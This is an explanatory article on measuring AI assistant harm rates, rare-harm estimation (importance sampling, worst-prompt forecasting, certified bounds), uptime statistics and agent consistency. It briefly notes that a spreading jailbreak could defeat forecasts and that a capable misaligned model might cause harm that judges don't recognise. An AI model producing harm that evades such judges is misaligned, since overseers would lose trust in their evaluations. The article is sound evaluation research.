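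Reading 2,000 conversations a day is expensive, and Rao and colleagues list the shortage of reliable labels as a major barrier to monitoring. An operator could instead run the detector on a model judge's flags. With the judge from the earlier example, doubling the harm rate would raise the share of flagged conversations only from 0.145% to 0.19%, so the detector would need roughly three times as many conversations for the same evidence. Machine labels are cheap enough to make that practical. An update to the judge could also set off the alarm, so people should check a sample of flags before attributing the alarm to the assistant.

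### Many categories at once

An operator might set separate limits for 20 categories of harm, such as self-harm, fraud and harassment. Suppose the assistant is exactly at the limit in all 20, each test has a 5% chance of false acceptance, and the results are independent. The chance of falsely accepting at least one category is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

and on average one category passes by luck. Whether this matters depends on how the operator uses the results.

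If the assistant must pass all 20 tests before release, the evaluator doesn't need to correct for multiple testing. A system that breaks any one of the limits has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, so its chance of passing all 20 is also at most 5%. But if each test passes a good category 80% of the time, an assistant that is good in all 20 categories passes overall only about 1% of the time. To raise this to 80%, each test has to pass a good category 98.9% of the time. With a limit of 0.1% and a good rate of 0.05% in every category, that takes about 44,000 conversations instead of 19,450. The evaluator can label the same conversations for all categories.

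The tests need a correction if a pass in any single category supports a claim, especially if the operator can choose which passes to advertise. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 20 categories, the permitted error for each is 0.25% instead of 5%. A clean-sample test then needs 5,989 conversations instead of 2,995, and a betting test must reach a wealth of 400 instead of 20. Richter and colleagues suggest the same correction for monitoring several behaviours with separate tolerances. It works even if the categories are related, as fraud and hacking may be, although it is then stricter than necessary.

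If a different team uses each result for its own decision, and nobody selects the best results afterwards, the operator may reasonably accept a 5% risk for each decision. Alarms need more care because false alarms from all the categories reach the same people. Twenty detectors that each raise one false alarm per million conversations together produce one every 50,000 conversations.

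## Harms too rare for ordinary sampling

Suppose the example assistant's operator also promises that at most 1 in a million conversations will contain instructions for making weapons. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 3 million clean conversations to confirm this, or three months of traffic. Measuring such a low rate takes even more. If the true probability *p* is small, the standard error of an estimate from *n* outputs, as a share of *p*, is about

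$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Estimating a harm probability of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10% requires a million outputs, of which about 100 will be harmful. Estimating a probability of 1 in a million with the same standard error requires 100 million outputs, more than eight years of the assistant's traffic. Evaluators can avoid some of this work if they have more information than the labels on a random sample, such as the probability of each output or a proof about part of the system.

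### An old limit in safety engineering

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software for missions of one to ten hours, with target failure probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion. For one-hour missions, showing that software meets the laxer target takes about 30 million hours of testing without a failure, or 3,400 years. The stricter target takes 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, did not remove the need for excessive testing.

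Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A requirement of less than one failure per billion hours prompted the paper, as they recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Strigini and Fenton (1996) wrote in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety* that nobody could yet soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software was in use. Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars and found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal failure to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers.

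A chat assistant is easier to test than an aircraft because an evaluator can generate millions of outputs in parallel. But someone still has to judge those outputs, and confirming that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in a billion conversations would require 3 billion conversations without harm, which is 250 years of the example assistant's traffic.

Redundancy is a common remedy. According to Butler and Finelli, it depends on the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. The same assumption matters when an operator adds a safety filter to an assistant. Suppose the assistant writes weapon instructions in 1 of 10,000 conversations and the filter misses 1 in 1,000 of them. If the two fail independently, the combined rate is 1 in 10 million. But if the assistant fails mainly on requests in an unusual language, and the filter doesn't work in that language either,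 the true rate could be close to 1 in 10,000. To confirm the filter's miss rate on the assistant's own failures, the evaluator would need about 3,000 such failures. Collecting them would take 30 million conversations, as many as testing the combined system directly.

### What 10,000 outputs reveal

The repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues shows how much a short test can miss. They sampled 10,000 outputs for each of 313 harmful requests, more than 3 million outputs per model. A small model trained as a judge scored each output from 0 to 1, and outputs scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

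| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models depended on the number of outputs per request. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after about 1,000 outputs.

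The last column does not distinguish a request that leads to harm once in 10,000 outputs from one that leads to harm in half of them. Ten thousand outputs are also too few to measure a very low probability. If exactly one of them is harmful, the 95% interval for that request's probability of harm runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs fewer outputs because the evaluator draws them from another model, the proposal, which produces harm more often. The evaluator then weights each harmful output to correct for the higher rate.

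Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the tested model answers a given prompt with output *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that the proposal does. As before, *h*(*x*) is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it is not. The harm probability of the prompt is the total probability of all harmful outputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by *Q*(*x*) does not change the total:

$$p=\sum_x P(x)\,h(x)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x)$$

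The right side is the average value of *h*(*x*)*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) for outputs that come from the proposal. Angell and colleagues therefore draw *k* outputs from the proposal and calculate

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Each term has the expected value *p*, so the estimate is unbiased for any *k*. The derivation fails only if the tested model can produce a harmful output that the proposal can't, because that output would then drop out of the sum. The variance is

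$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_x\frac{P(x)^2}{Q(x)}\,h(x)-p^2\right)$$

A harmful output greatly increases the variance if the tested model produces it much more often than the proposal does. The variance would be zero if the proposal produced only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the tested model. But building that proposal would require already knowing which outputs are harmful and how likely each one is.

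Suppose a model can answer a prompt in only three ways:

| Output | Tested model | Proposal | Weight *P*/*Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | 2 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.002% | 40% | 0.00005 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.008% | 10% | 0.0008 |

The true harm probability is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. If the evaluator draws 500 outputs from the proposal and gets 250 refusals, 200 As and 50 Bs, the refusals count as zero and the estimate is

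$$\frac{200\times 0.00005+50\times 0.0008}{500}=0.0001$$

The standard error is about 10% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 900,000 outputs for the same precision.

The savings are much smaller in practice, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the tested model gives each of 200 tokens 2% less probability than the proposal does, the answer's weight is only 0.018. Small differences between the two models can therefore make the weights vary enormously.

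Angell and colleagues report that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than ordinary sampling. On the harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 outputs from the proposal mostly matched the probabilities they measured with 10,000 ordinary outputs. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts. They tested each with 20 leading but harmless questions. The reduction was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer than made-up facts.

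They also write that 500 outputs are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Their comparison can confirm only the rough size of such estimates, because 10,000 ordinary outputs contain about one harmful output at that rate. They left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harm, so the comparison doesn't check their smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request. The larger estimates have better support. For 100 requests, they drew 100 ordinary outputs for the original wording and 100 for the rewording with the highest estimated risk. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests that led to harm rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the rewording.

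### Harms the proposal rarely produces

Now suppose the proposal gives answer A half the time but answer B only once in 100,000 outputs. The weight of B is then 8. Over 99% of samples of 500 contain no B, and their estimates are around 0.002%, a fifth of the true value. The calculated standard error is under 5% of the estimate, so the estimate looks reliable. If a single B appears, it adds 8/500 to the estimate, which rises to 1.6%, about 160 times the true value. The estimator is still unbiased, but almost no estimate is close to the true value.

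Answer B could stand for a subtle error in medical advice if the proposal differs from the tested model only in being more willing to comply with openly harmful requests. Angell and colleagues choose a proposal that can produce every output the tested model can, which meets the condition for an unbiased estimate. But if the proposal has only a tiny probability of producing B, a sample of 500 will probably not include it.

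An evaluator can reduce this problem by drawing a tenth of the outputs from the tested model itself and calculating the weights for this mixture, which keeps every weight to at most 10. But if the proposal never produces some kind of harm, only about 50 of the 500 outputs could contain it, and by the rule of three a valid 95% upper bound can't be below about 6%. Importance sampling can therefore measure known kinds of harm with fewer outputs, but ruling out unknown kinds takes as many ordinary outputs as before.

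### From one prompt to a harm rate

Averaging the estimates for many random prompts gives an estimate of the assistant's harm rate, but importance sampling reduces only the randomness of the outputs, so the result still depends on which prompts are drawn. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations contains a request for weapon instructions and the assistant complies 1% of the time, for a harm rate of 1 in a million. A random sample of 2,000 conversations has an 82% chance of containing no such request. The estimated rate of giving weapon instructions would then be zero, even if the harm probability of every prompt in the sample were known exactly.

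The evaluator could instead use a classifier to search a million conversations for these requests and find about 100. The evaluator could then sample 500 outputs from the proposal for each request, estimate the requests' average probability of harm, and multiply it by their share of traffic. This requires judging 50,000 outputs instead of millions, but the estimate would omit any harm from requests that the classifier misses.

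### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer may care more about the most dangerous prompt than about the average, which is the quantity that MAX expresses in Quantitative Hyper-Logic. The more prompts users send, the worse the worst one is likely to be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict this growth from a small evaluation. They convert each prompt's harm probability *p* into a score:

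$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

A probability of 1% has a score of −1.53, and a probability of 5% has a score of −1.10. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of *S*(*ψ*), the share of prompts that score above *ψ*:

$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

Among *n* prompts, the worst one should score at about the level that a share 1/*n* of prompts exceeds. Setting *S*(*ψ*) to 1/*n* gives the forecast

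$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Suppose an evaluation uses 1,000 prompts, and the line passes through 1% for the worst prompt in 100 and 5% for the worst in 1,000. The score then rises by 0.43 with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the forecast is about 14% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 28% for the worst in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, in which the largest of many independent values tends to follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, partly by analogy with the way language models improve with more training. Under this assumption, the forecast approaches 100% as the number of prompts grows, reaching 90% at about 60 billion prompts in the example. The line can therefore be used to predict when a dangerous prompt will appear, but not to show that none exists. Ahmadian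 and Torfah's curve can have a maximum below 100%.

In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals or biological agents. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from small sets of these prompts and compared them with the worst prompt in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. Some misses were much larger, which raised the average error to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line-based forecasts.

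Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate without sampling. This probability is lower than the chance of a harmful answer, because an assistant can give the same information in other words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team drew 100 to 500 outputs per prompt and searched them for a keyword. The average error for up to 10,000 prompts was only a factor of about 1.5, but the probabilities were larger, which leaves less room for error.

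Drawing only 100 outputs per prompt can also create a pattern where none exists. If 1,000 prompts all had a harm probability of exactly 1%, about 18 of them would produce four or more harmful outputs by chance. The ten highest measured probabilities would therefore be 4% or more, and the line would predict prompts with even higher probabilities at larger scale.

A more serious problem arises if the most dangerous prompts have a different cause from those in the evaluation. Suppose 1 in 50,000 prompts contains a jailbreak that works 90% of the time. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing it. If it does, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would stay at 28%, even though they would have an 86% chance of containing the jailbreak.

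Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation may miss the extreme tail, and they did not test what happens when the kinds of prompts change. They suggest taking evaluation prompts from past traffic or a small beta test and updating the forecast as real prompts arrive. This would help with gradual changes, but probably not with a jailbreak that spreads overnight. They also expect the method to work for billions of prompts, although their tests covered at most a thousandfold increase.

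Angell and colleagues suggest that their importance-sampling estimates could replace the single-sentence probabilities in such forecasts. Their own forecast for unseen prompts does not fit a line. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of evaluated prompts with a harm probability of at most *τ*, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds *τ* is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if 1% of evaluated prompts have a harm probability above 10%, a set of 100 new prompts has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The team tested this on 7,725 rewordings of the harmful requests, using 30% of them to forecast the worst prompts among the rest. The forecasts were close, but they are weaker evidence about entirely new requests, because the split was random and nearly every request in the second group also had rewordings in the first. The formula also can't predict a prompt worse than any in the evaluation,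 because *F* is 1 above the highest probability observed.

### Lower bounds that are certain

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound on one prompt's harm probability that is always correct, rather than correct in 95% of repetitions. A model's possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds one token with a known probability. Multiplying the probabilities along the path to an answer gives that answer's exact probability. A search program looks for harmful answers in this tree and adds up their probabilities. If it finds one harmful answer with a probability of 3 in 10 million and another with a probability of 1 in 10 million, the prompt's harm probability is at least 4 in 10 million.

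The method assumes that if the beginning of an output is harmful, every continuation is harmful too, so the program can stop there and count all the continuations at once. A poor search lowers the bound and makes it less useful, but doesn't make it false.

In experiments with Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B, the highest lower bound was about 1.3 in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no harm and gave upper bounds between 4% and 28%. The upper bounds were this high because 1,000 tokens were only enough for about 11 to 95 answers.

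A lower bound of 1.3 in a million refutes a claim that the model never answers that prompt harmfully. It also refutes a limit of 1 in a million, but not a limit of 0.1%. No lower bound can confirm a limit, because every answer the search has not explored might be harmful. To confirm a limit of 0.1%, the search would have to find harmless answers with a total probability of at least 99.9%. This might work for a model that nearly always refuses in one of a few short sentences. It would be harder for longer answers, which have so many possible wordings that each one is extremely unlikely.

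The bound applies to one prompt at fixed settings, which include sampling only from the 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step. That prompt contributes to the overall harm rate only in proportion to how often users send it. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method to distributions of prompts.

The result also depends on the judge. In three of the experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, but a harmless warning could contain the same word. People can correct this by reading the answers the search finds and removing the harmless ones from the total.

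### Proving part of the input space safe

To show with few samples that harm is very rare, an evaluator needs some guarantee about untested inputs. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), Ray and Thakkar get this guarantee by combining proof with sampling. Their tool divides a program's possible inputs into regions and uses a solver, which searches for logical proofs, to try to prove that the program behaves correctly throughout a region. If the solver fails, the tool samples inputs from that region alone.

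If the unproved regions receive a share *w* of all inputs and have a failure rate of *p_R*, the overall failure rate is *w* × *p_R*. To show with 95% confidence that it is at most *L*, the evaluator needs about

$$n=\frac{3w}{L}$$

runs from the unproved regions, all without a failure. For a limit of 1 in a billion, sampling alone takes 3 billion runs. If proofs cover all but a thousandth of the inputs, 3 million are enough, and if they cover all but a millionth, 3,000 are enough. If *w* itself is at most *L*, the evaluator doesn't need to sample at all.

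These savings were calculated rather than measured in experiments. Ray and Thakkar tested the tool on 126 small programs from a software verification competition. It determined the rate exactly for 59 programs, compared with 51 for proof alone and none for sampling alone. Sampling alone gave a narrower interval for the typical program. In another test, it was more efficient when the event was more common than about 1 in 100. The combination is most useful when failures are rare and confined to regions that the tool can identify.

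If someone could prove that the example assistant never causes harm in the 98% of conversations on ordinary subjects, about 60 clean conversations on risky subjects would confirm the 0.1% limit, instead of 2,995. But as Nazeri and colleagues point out, existing verification methods don't readily apply to language models, because their inputs and outputs are too complex. Classifying a subject as ordinary doesn't prove that the model's answers about it are harmless.

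Proofs are more realistic for the conventional software around a model. Suppose such software answers 60% of requests with fixed replies, and people have checked which requests receive which reply. The evaluator then needs to sample only the other 40%, which reduces the clean sample needed from about 3,000 to 1,200. If the assistant can issue refunds, a programmer might also prove that, whatever the model writes, the payment system rejects any refund above €100 that a person hasn't approved.

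Harmful text is harder to rule out by proof because nobody can define it precisely enough. A programmer can prove that a filter blocks every reply containing a listed word, but not that every harmful reply contains one.

As with stratified sampling, the evaluator has to know what share of current inputs falls in the unproved regions. Ray and Thakkar assume that the input distribution is known exactly and leave uncertainty about it to future work.

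### Access to output probabilities

For importance sampling, the evaluator has to calculate the probability that the tested model would give an answer that another model wrote. Developers can do this, but customers of commercial services often can't. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs access to the model's weights (its internal parameters), and suggest that later versions might need only output probabilities and the ability to supply the beginning of an answer.

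If a model reasons before it answers, the evaluator needs the joint probability of the reasoning and the answer, which outsiders can't calculate when the developer hides the reasoning. In a conversation of several turns, the evaluator also has to simulate the user and multiply the weights from each turn together. Angell and colleagues describe both extensions but have not tested them.

The method of Nazeri and colleagues requires the model's probabilities for every next token it explores. An outside evaluator who can't see those probabilities can still use the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, but has to estimate each prompt's harm probability by repeated sampling.

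### Judge errors larger than the harm rate

If the true harm probability is 1 in 10,000, a judge with a specificity of 99.9% wrongly flags about ten harmless outputs for every harmful one. Importance sampling can increase the effect of these mistakes on the estimate. In the example with three possible answers, a refusal has a weight of 2, because the tested model refuses twice as often as the proposal. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 500 outputs, the estimate rises by 2/500, or 0.4 percentage points, which is 40 times the true probability. People should therefore check the flagged outputs with the largest weights first. Missed harm matters less, because a judge that misses a tenth of each kind of harmful answer lowers the estimate by only a tenth.

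False flags could also have inflated the results of the repeated-sampling experiment. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 refusals at random, 63% of requests to a model that always refused would show at least one "harmful" output in 10,000. The judge appears to have been more accurate than this on Olmo-3-7B. It flagged none of the 10,000 outputs for 82% of the requests, which would be very unlikely if it wrongly flagged many more than 2 in 100,000 of Olmo's refusals. Its error rate could still be higher for other models, whose refusals may read differently.

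Angell and colleagues accept that judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned model might cause harm that judges don't recognise. They also argue that better judges will use more computing power per output, which would make methods that need fewer outputs more valuable.

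## Uptime and other measures over time

An operator may also promise that the assistant will be up 99.9% of the month. Across all runs, uptime (the share of time in which a service is available and working as specified) is a hyperproperty, like the harm rate. But the data usually come from one long record instead of many separate conversations, so it is harder to tell how much evidence a month of data provides.

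### What counts as up

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so an uptime of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of failure. Suppose that in one month the assistant gives no answers for 20 minutes, answers far too slowly for another 60, and answers without its safety filter for another 120.

| The assistant counts as up if it | Minutes down | Uptime |
|---|---|---|
| answers at all | 20 | 99.95% |
| answers in time | 80 | 99.81% |
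| answers in time with its safety filter running | 200 | 99.54% |

The assistant meets the uptime promise only under the first definition, which counts whether it answers and ignores whether the filter is working. About 2,800 of the month's 1 million conversations took place without the filter. The operator could prevent this by making the assistant stop answering whenever the filter fails, but uptime under the first definition would then fall to 99.68%, so the safer design would score worse.

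The definition also needs a threshold for partial failures. In one service agreement, the software company Atlassian counts a minute as down only if more than 5% of a customer's requests fail. A service that failed 4% of requests all month would have an uptime of 100%. Counting successful requests instead of minutes would give 96%, and would also give an outage at a busy time more weight than one at a quiet time.

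### Failures and repairs

Engineers calculate long-run uptime from two averages:

$$\text{uptime}=\frac{\text{MTBF}}{\text{MTBF}+\text{MTTR}}$$

Here, the mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average time from a repair to the next failure. The mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average length of an outage. If the assistant runs for 500 hours between failures and each repair takes 30 minutes, its uptime is 500/500.5, or 99.9%.

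A three-minute outage after every 50 hours and a five-hour outage after every 5,000 hours (about seven months) both give an uptime of about 99.9%. In the second case, most months have no downtime, but a month with an outage has an uptime of only 99.3%. One month without downtime is therefore weak evidence about the long-run average.

### Why probes are not independent samples

Suppose a monitoring program sends the assistant a test request every minute, and 43 of the month's 43,200 requests fail. If the results were independent, the 95% interval for uptime would run from 99.87% to 99.93%. But if all 43 failures came from one outage, the evaluator has seen only one event. One outage in a month gives a 95% interval of 0.025 to 5.6 outages a month for the long-run average. If each outage lasts 43 minutes, the true uptime could be anywhere from 99.45% to almost 100%. Sending a request every second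 would produce 2.6 million results but still record only one outage.

If outages are rare and *D* is the length of an outage in minutes, the design effect for one-minute probes is about

$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[D^2]}{\mathrm{E}[D]}$$

If all outages last 30 minutes, the design effect is 30, so a month of probes is equivalent to about 1,440 independent ones. If half the outages last 5 minutes and half last 55, the average is still 30 minutes, but the design effect is 51 and the probes are equivalent to only about 850 independent ones.

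### A published uptime figure

Anthropic (2026) reported on its status page that claude.ai had an uptime of 99.36% over the 90 days to 26 August. Ninety days have 2,160 hours, so the remaining 0.64% amounts to 13.8 hours. An uptime of 99.9% would have allowed 2.2 hours.

This figure leaves out many problems. Anthropic uses Atlassian's Statuspage software. An Atlassian employee replying to *How do Stauspage calculate Availability* (Hulamani, 2021) explained that only partial and major outages lower the uptime figure. According to a reply to *How is the status page availability calculated?* (ServiceDesk, 2020), maintenance and degraded performance do not. Statuspage also gives partial outages less than full weight, according to *Comparing Uptime*, a page by its competitor Sorry. Customers also can't tell from the figure whether the answers were correct or the safety filters were running.

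Anthropic's status page lists 15 incidents from 12 to 26 August. One affected only connections to Google's products, and another affected only the status page. Two others overlapped and can count as one, which leaves 12 disruptions. They lasted 20.3 hours in total, more than the 13.8 hours of downtime that the official figure implies for the whole 90 days. Where Anthropic did not state when a disruption began and ended, this total uses the times of Anthropic's first and last posts about it. Some disruptions affected only one model or product, so many users may not have noticed them.

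Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026), an independent tracker, used an even broader measure and found at least one open incident in 8% of July's hours.

OpenAI (2026) reported 99.91% uptime for ChatGPT from December 2025 to March 2026. It warned that its figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so the availability a customer sees may differ. The two companies' figures cover different months and may use different definitions, so they are a poor basis for comparing the services' reliability.

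### Intervals from outages or blocks of time

To calculate an interval that allows for long outages, the evaluator can treat each outage as one observation. If outages start independently and at a constant average rate, the standard error of the total downtime is approximately

$$\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}$$

where *d_i* is the length of outage *i*. Anthropic's 12 disruptions lasted 1,218 minutes in total, and the formula gives a standard error of 453 minutes. The 95% interval is therefore 331 to 2,105 minutes, or 1.6% to 10.4% of the 14 days from 12 to 25 August. Treating every minute as independent would give a much narrower interval, 5.7% to 6.4%. Just two disruptions, each over four hours long, account for 63% of the sum under the square root.

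Another method is to divide the record into blocks of time and treat each block's downtime as one observation. Disruption averaged 87 minutes a day over the 14 days, with a standard deviation of 98 minutes. This gives a standard error of 26 minutes and a 95% interval of 31 to 143 minutes a day, or 2.1% to 10.0% of the time.

The blocks have to be long enough to be roughly independent of each other. Days may be too short here, since two disruptions ran past midnight, and nine days with disruptions came before three without any. Weeks would be safer, but two weeks are too few for a useful confidence interval.

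Long outages also make it difficult to tell whether a service has improved. For the 90 days to 10 June, Anthropic had reported an uptime of 98.82% for claude.ai, or 25.5 hours of downtime. If outages varied in length as much as the August disruptions did, the standard error of the difference between this and the later 13.8 hours is about 10 hours, so the fall could easily be chance.

### After a period without outages

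If outages occur at an average rate of *λ* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate:

$$\lambda\le\frac{3}{T}$$

The rule of three applies to time as well as to conversations. After a 720-hour month without an outage, the evaluator can conclude that outages happen at most three times a month on average, or once every 240 hours.

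The bound limits how often outages happen, but not how long they last. If every outage takes 30 minutes, three a month would mean an uptime of about 99.8%, so even a month without an outage would not confirm a promise of 99.9%. Confirming it would take about 1,500 hours (two months) without an outage. If outages could last a full day, it would take about 72,000 hours (eight years).

Anthropic reported 100% uptime for its government service over the 90 days to 26 August. Even if the service had no outages in that time, the upper bound on the outage rate would still be one a month. Uptime for the 90 days to 10 June was 99.92%, or about 1.7 hours of downtime.

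### When one run can stand for the average

All these calculations assume that one service's record represents its long-run behaviour. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) uses two coins to show how this assumption can fail. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If someone picks a coin at random before every toss, the share of heads in any long run of tosses approaches 50%. If they pick a coin once and keep tossing it, the average across many runs is still 50%, but each run approaches either 90% or 10%.

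The same could happen if 1 in 100 of the assistant's servers started with its safety filter switched off and stayed that way. The filter would be running 99% of the time on average across servers, but an evaluator who watched one server for a year would see the filter either always on or always off. To estimate the average, the evaluator has to sample many servers.

Henzinger and colleagues design monitors, programs that watch one run and update an interval for its long-run average after every observation. Their main application is fairness, for example whether a bank grants loans to two groups at similar rates. The monitors treat the system as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, and they allow some of the state to be hidden. For a system with hidden states, they require that:

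- the system can get from any state to any other, so no change is permanent;
- it returns to each state within a finite time on average and does not follow a fixed cycle;
- it has already run long enough for the share of time in each state to settle;
- the evaluator knows an upper limit *τ* on the mixing time, which is roughly how long the system takes to forget its starting state.

For yes-or-no observations such as up or down, the interval after *t* observations is the observed average plus or minus

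$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{9\tau\ln(2/\delta)}{2t}}$$

where *δ* is the permitted error probability. Without the 9*τ*, this would be Hoeffding's formula for independent samples, so 9*τ* acts as a design effect. With one observation a minute, a mixing time of at most 60 minutes and *δ* = 0.05, a month of data gives a margin of 15 percentage points. A margin of 0.05 points would take about 7,600 years. Like Hoeffding's formula for harm rates, it is far too cautious when failures are rare.

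Henzinger and colleagues also give a confidence sequence for evaluators who want to check the results repeatedly. Its margin for the same month would be about 40 points.

If the monitor can see the full state, it needs fewer assumptions and gives narrower intervals. It then estimates the probability of each change of state and combines these in a formula. For a service with only two states, up and down, the formula would be

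$$\text{uptime}=\frac{r}{f+r}$$

where *f* is the chance per minute that a working service fails and *r* is the chance per minute that a failed one recovers. With *f* = 1/30,000 and *r* = 1/30, this gives 99.9%, the same as the earlier example with 500 hours and 30 minutes. But even this kind of monitor requires a finite chain in which every state can lead to every other, as *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) points out.

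Some systems have no long-run average. Henzinger and colleagues describe a sequence that alternates between runs of zeros and runs of ones, with each run twice as long as the last. Its average keeps swinging between one third and two thirds forever. A more ordinary problem is that operators keep updating their services, and after each update the evaluator has to start a new record, as with harm rates.

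### Agents that have to succeed every time

An AI agent carries out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a booking system. Someone who relies on it every day needs it to work repeatedly, which average success doesn't measure. If an agent succeeds on 90% of independent attempts at a task, the probability that it succeeds on all of eight attempts is

$$0.9^8\approx 43\%$$

Researchers call this measure pass^*k*, for *k* attempts. The similar-looking pass@*k* is the probability of at least one success, which is almost 100% here.

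If attempts are independent, an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a 43% chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task. Another agent might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth. Its average is also 90%, but it succeeds on all eight attempts for 90% of tasks, and its operator could find the tasks it fails and give them to people. Attempts can also fail together for reasons outside the agent, such as an outage of the model's API that spans all eight.

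Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how often agents repeat their own results. The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety. The agents made five attempts at each of 165 general research tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The team set the temperature to zero where possible, so the results may overstate how consistent agents are at the higher temperatures that some tasks need.

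For each task, the team calculated outcome consistency as

$$(2\hat p-1)^2$$

where *p̂* is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four out of five scores 0.36, and three out of five scores 0.04. The agent's score is the average over tasks.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. With five attempts per task, a score of 0.87 means the agent had mixed results on 14% to 20% of tasks, and a score of 0.55 means it had mixed results on 47% to 70%. The first version of the study scored every mixed task as zero because of a mistake in the formula, so its consistency scores are not comparable with these.

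Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outcome consistency remains low even in recent models. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability. (They report safety separately because an average could hide rare disasters.) Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions on each attempt but in a different order, and the computing power they used varied a lot.

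An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so high consistency is not always good. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 17% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one that succeeds 50% of the time scores 0.55. Running each task only five times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. A task on which an agent has a 50% chance of success should score 0, but it scores 0.2 on average, because five attempts can't split evenly and sometimes split four to one or five to none. An operator who needs to know whether an agent will succeed eight times in a row should therefore run each task at least eight times and report pass^8 directly.

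The study leaves out uptime and repair time because they depend on the infrastructure that runs the agent. But users experience outages as well as the agent's own failures. If the service is up 99% of the time and the agent succeeds on 90% of attempts while it is up, a request made at a random time has about an 89% chance of success.

Rabanser and colleagues also argue that classical measures such as mean time between failures don't yet transfer to agents, because these measures need a clear definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions. This is a fair objection to a single figure for agents in general, but the operator of one service can specify all three requirements, for instance by counting wrong refunds among last month's booking requests. If the agent handles 1,000 such requests a day and issues a wrong refund once in 5,000, its mean time between failures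 is five days.

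## Checking a harm rate that someone else reports

Suppose the example assistant's operator announces that 0.05% of conversations contain harm. A reader can't tell from this figure alone whether the operator has shown that it kept its promise of at most 0.1%. If the evaluator found 1 harmful conversation in 2,000, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.001% to 0.28%, and its upper end is far above the limit. If the evaluator found 50 in 100,000, the interval runs from 0.037% to 0.066%, which is entirely below the limit.

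### What a reader needs to know

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Unit | A rate per reply can be much lower than a rate per conversation or per user |
| Target population | A rate on difficult prompts is not a rate in ordinary traffic |
| Sample size | A small sample leaves a wide interval |
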